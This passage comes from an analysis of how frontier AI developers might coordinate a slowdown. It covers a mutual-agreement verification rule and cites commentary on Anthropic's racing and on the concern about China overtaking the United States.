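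Verification still helps when the developers can't exchange money. Once the danger is public, only the benefits are private, so the developers can use the same rule as a committee with private values and go ahead only if both agree. In the example above, the rule correctly stops the project when developer 1's benefit and evidence are 7 and 3. It also stops the project when they are 5 and 1, which forgoes a gain of 1. The rule binds only developers who have given up the option of going ahead alone.

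In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that a company in the race can produce enough restraint by setting an example, since Anthropic's own effort to build more powerful systems encourages others to do the same. The Indian Express reports Amodei's condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Meeting that condition would require knowing how fast Chinese developers are moving, but the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators no access to those developers.
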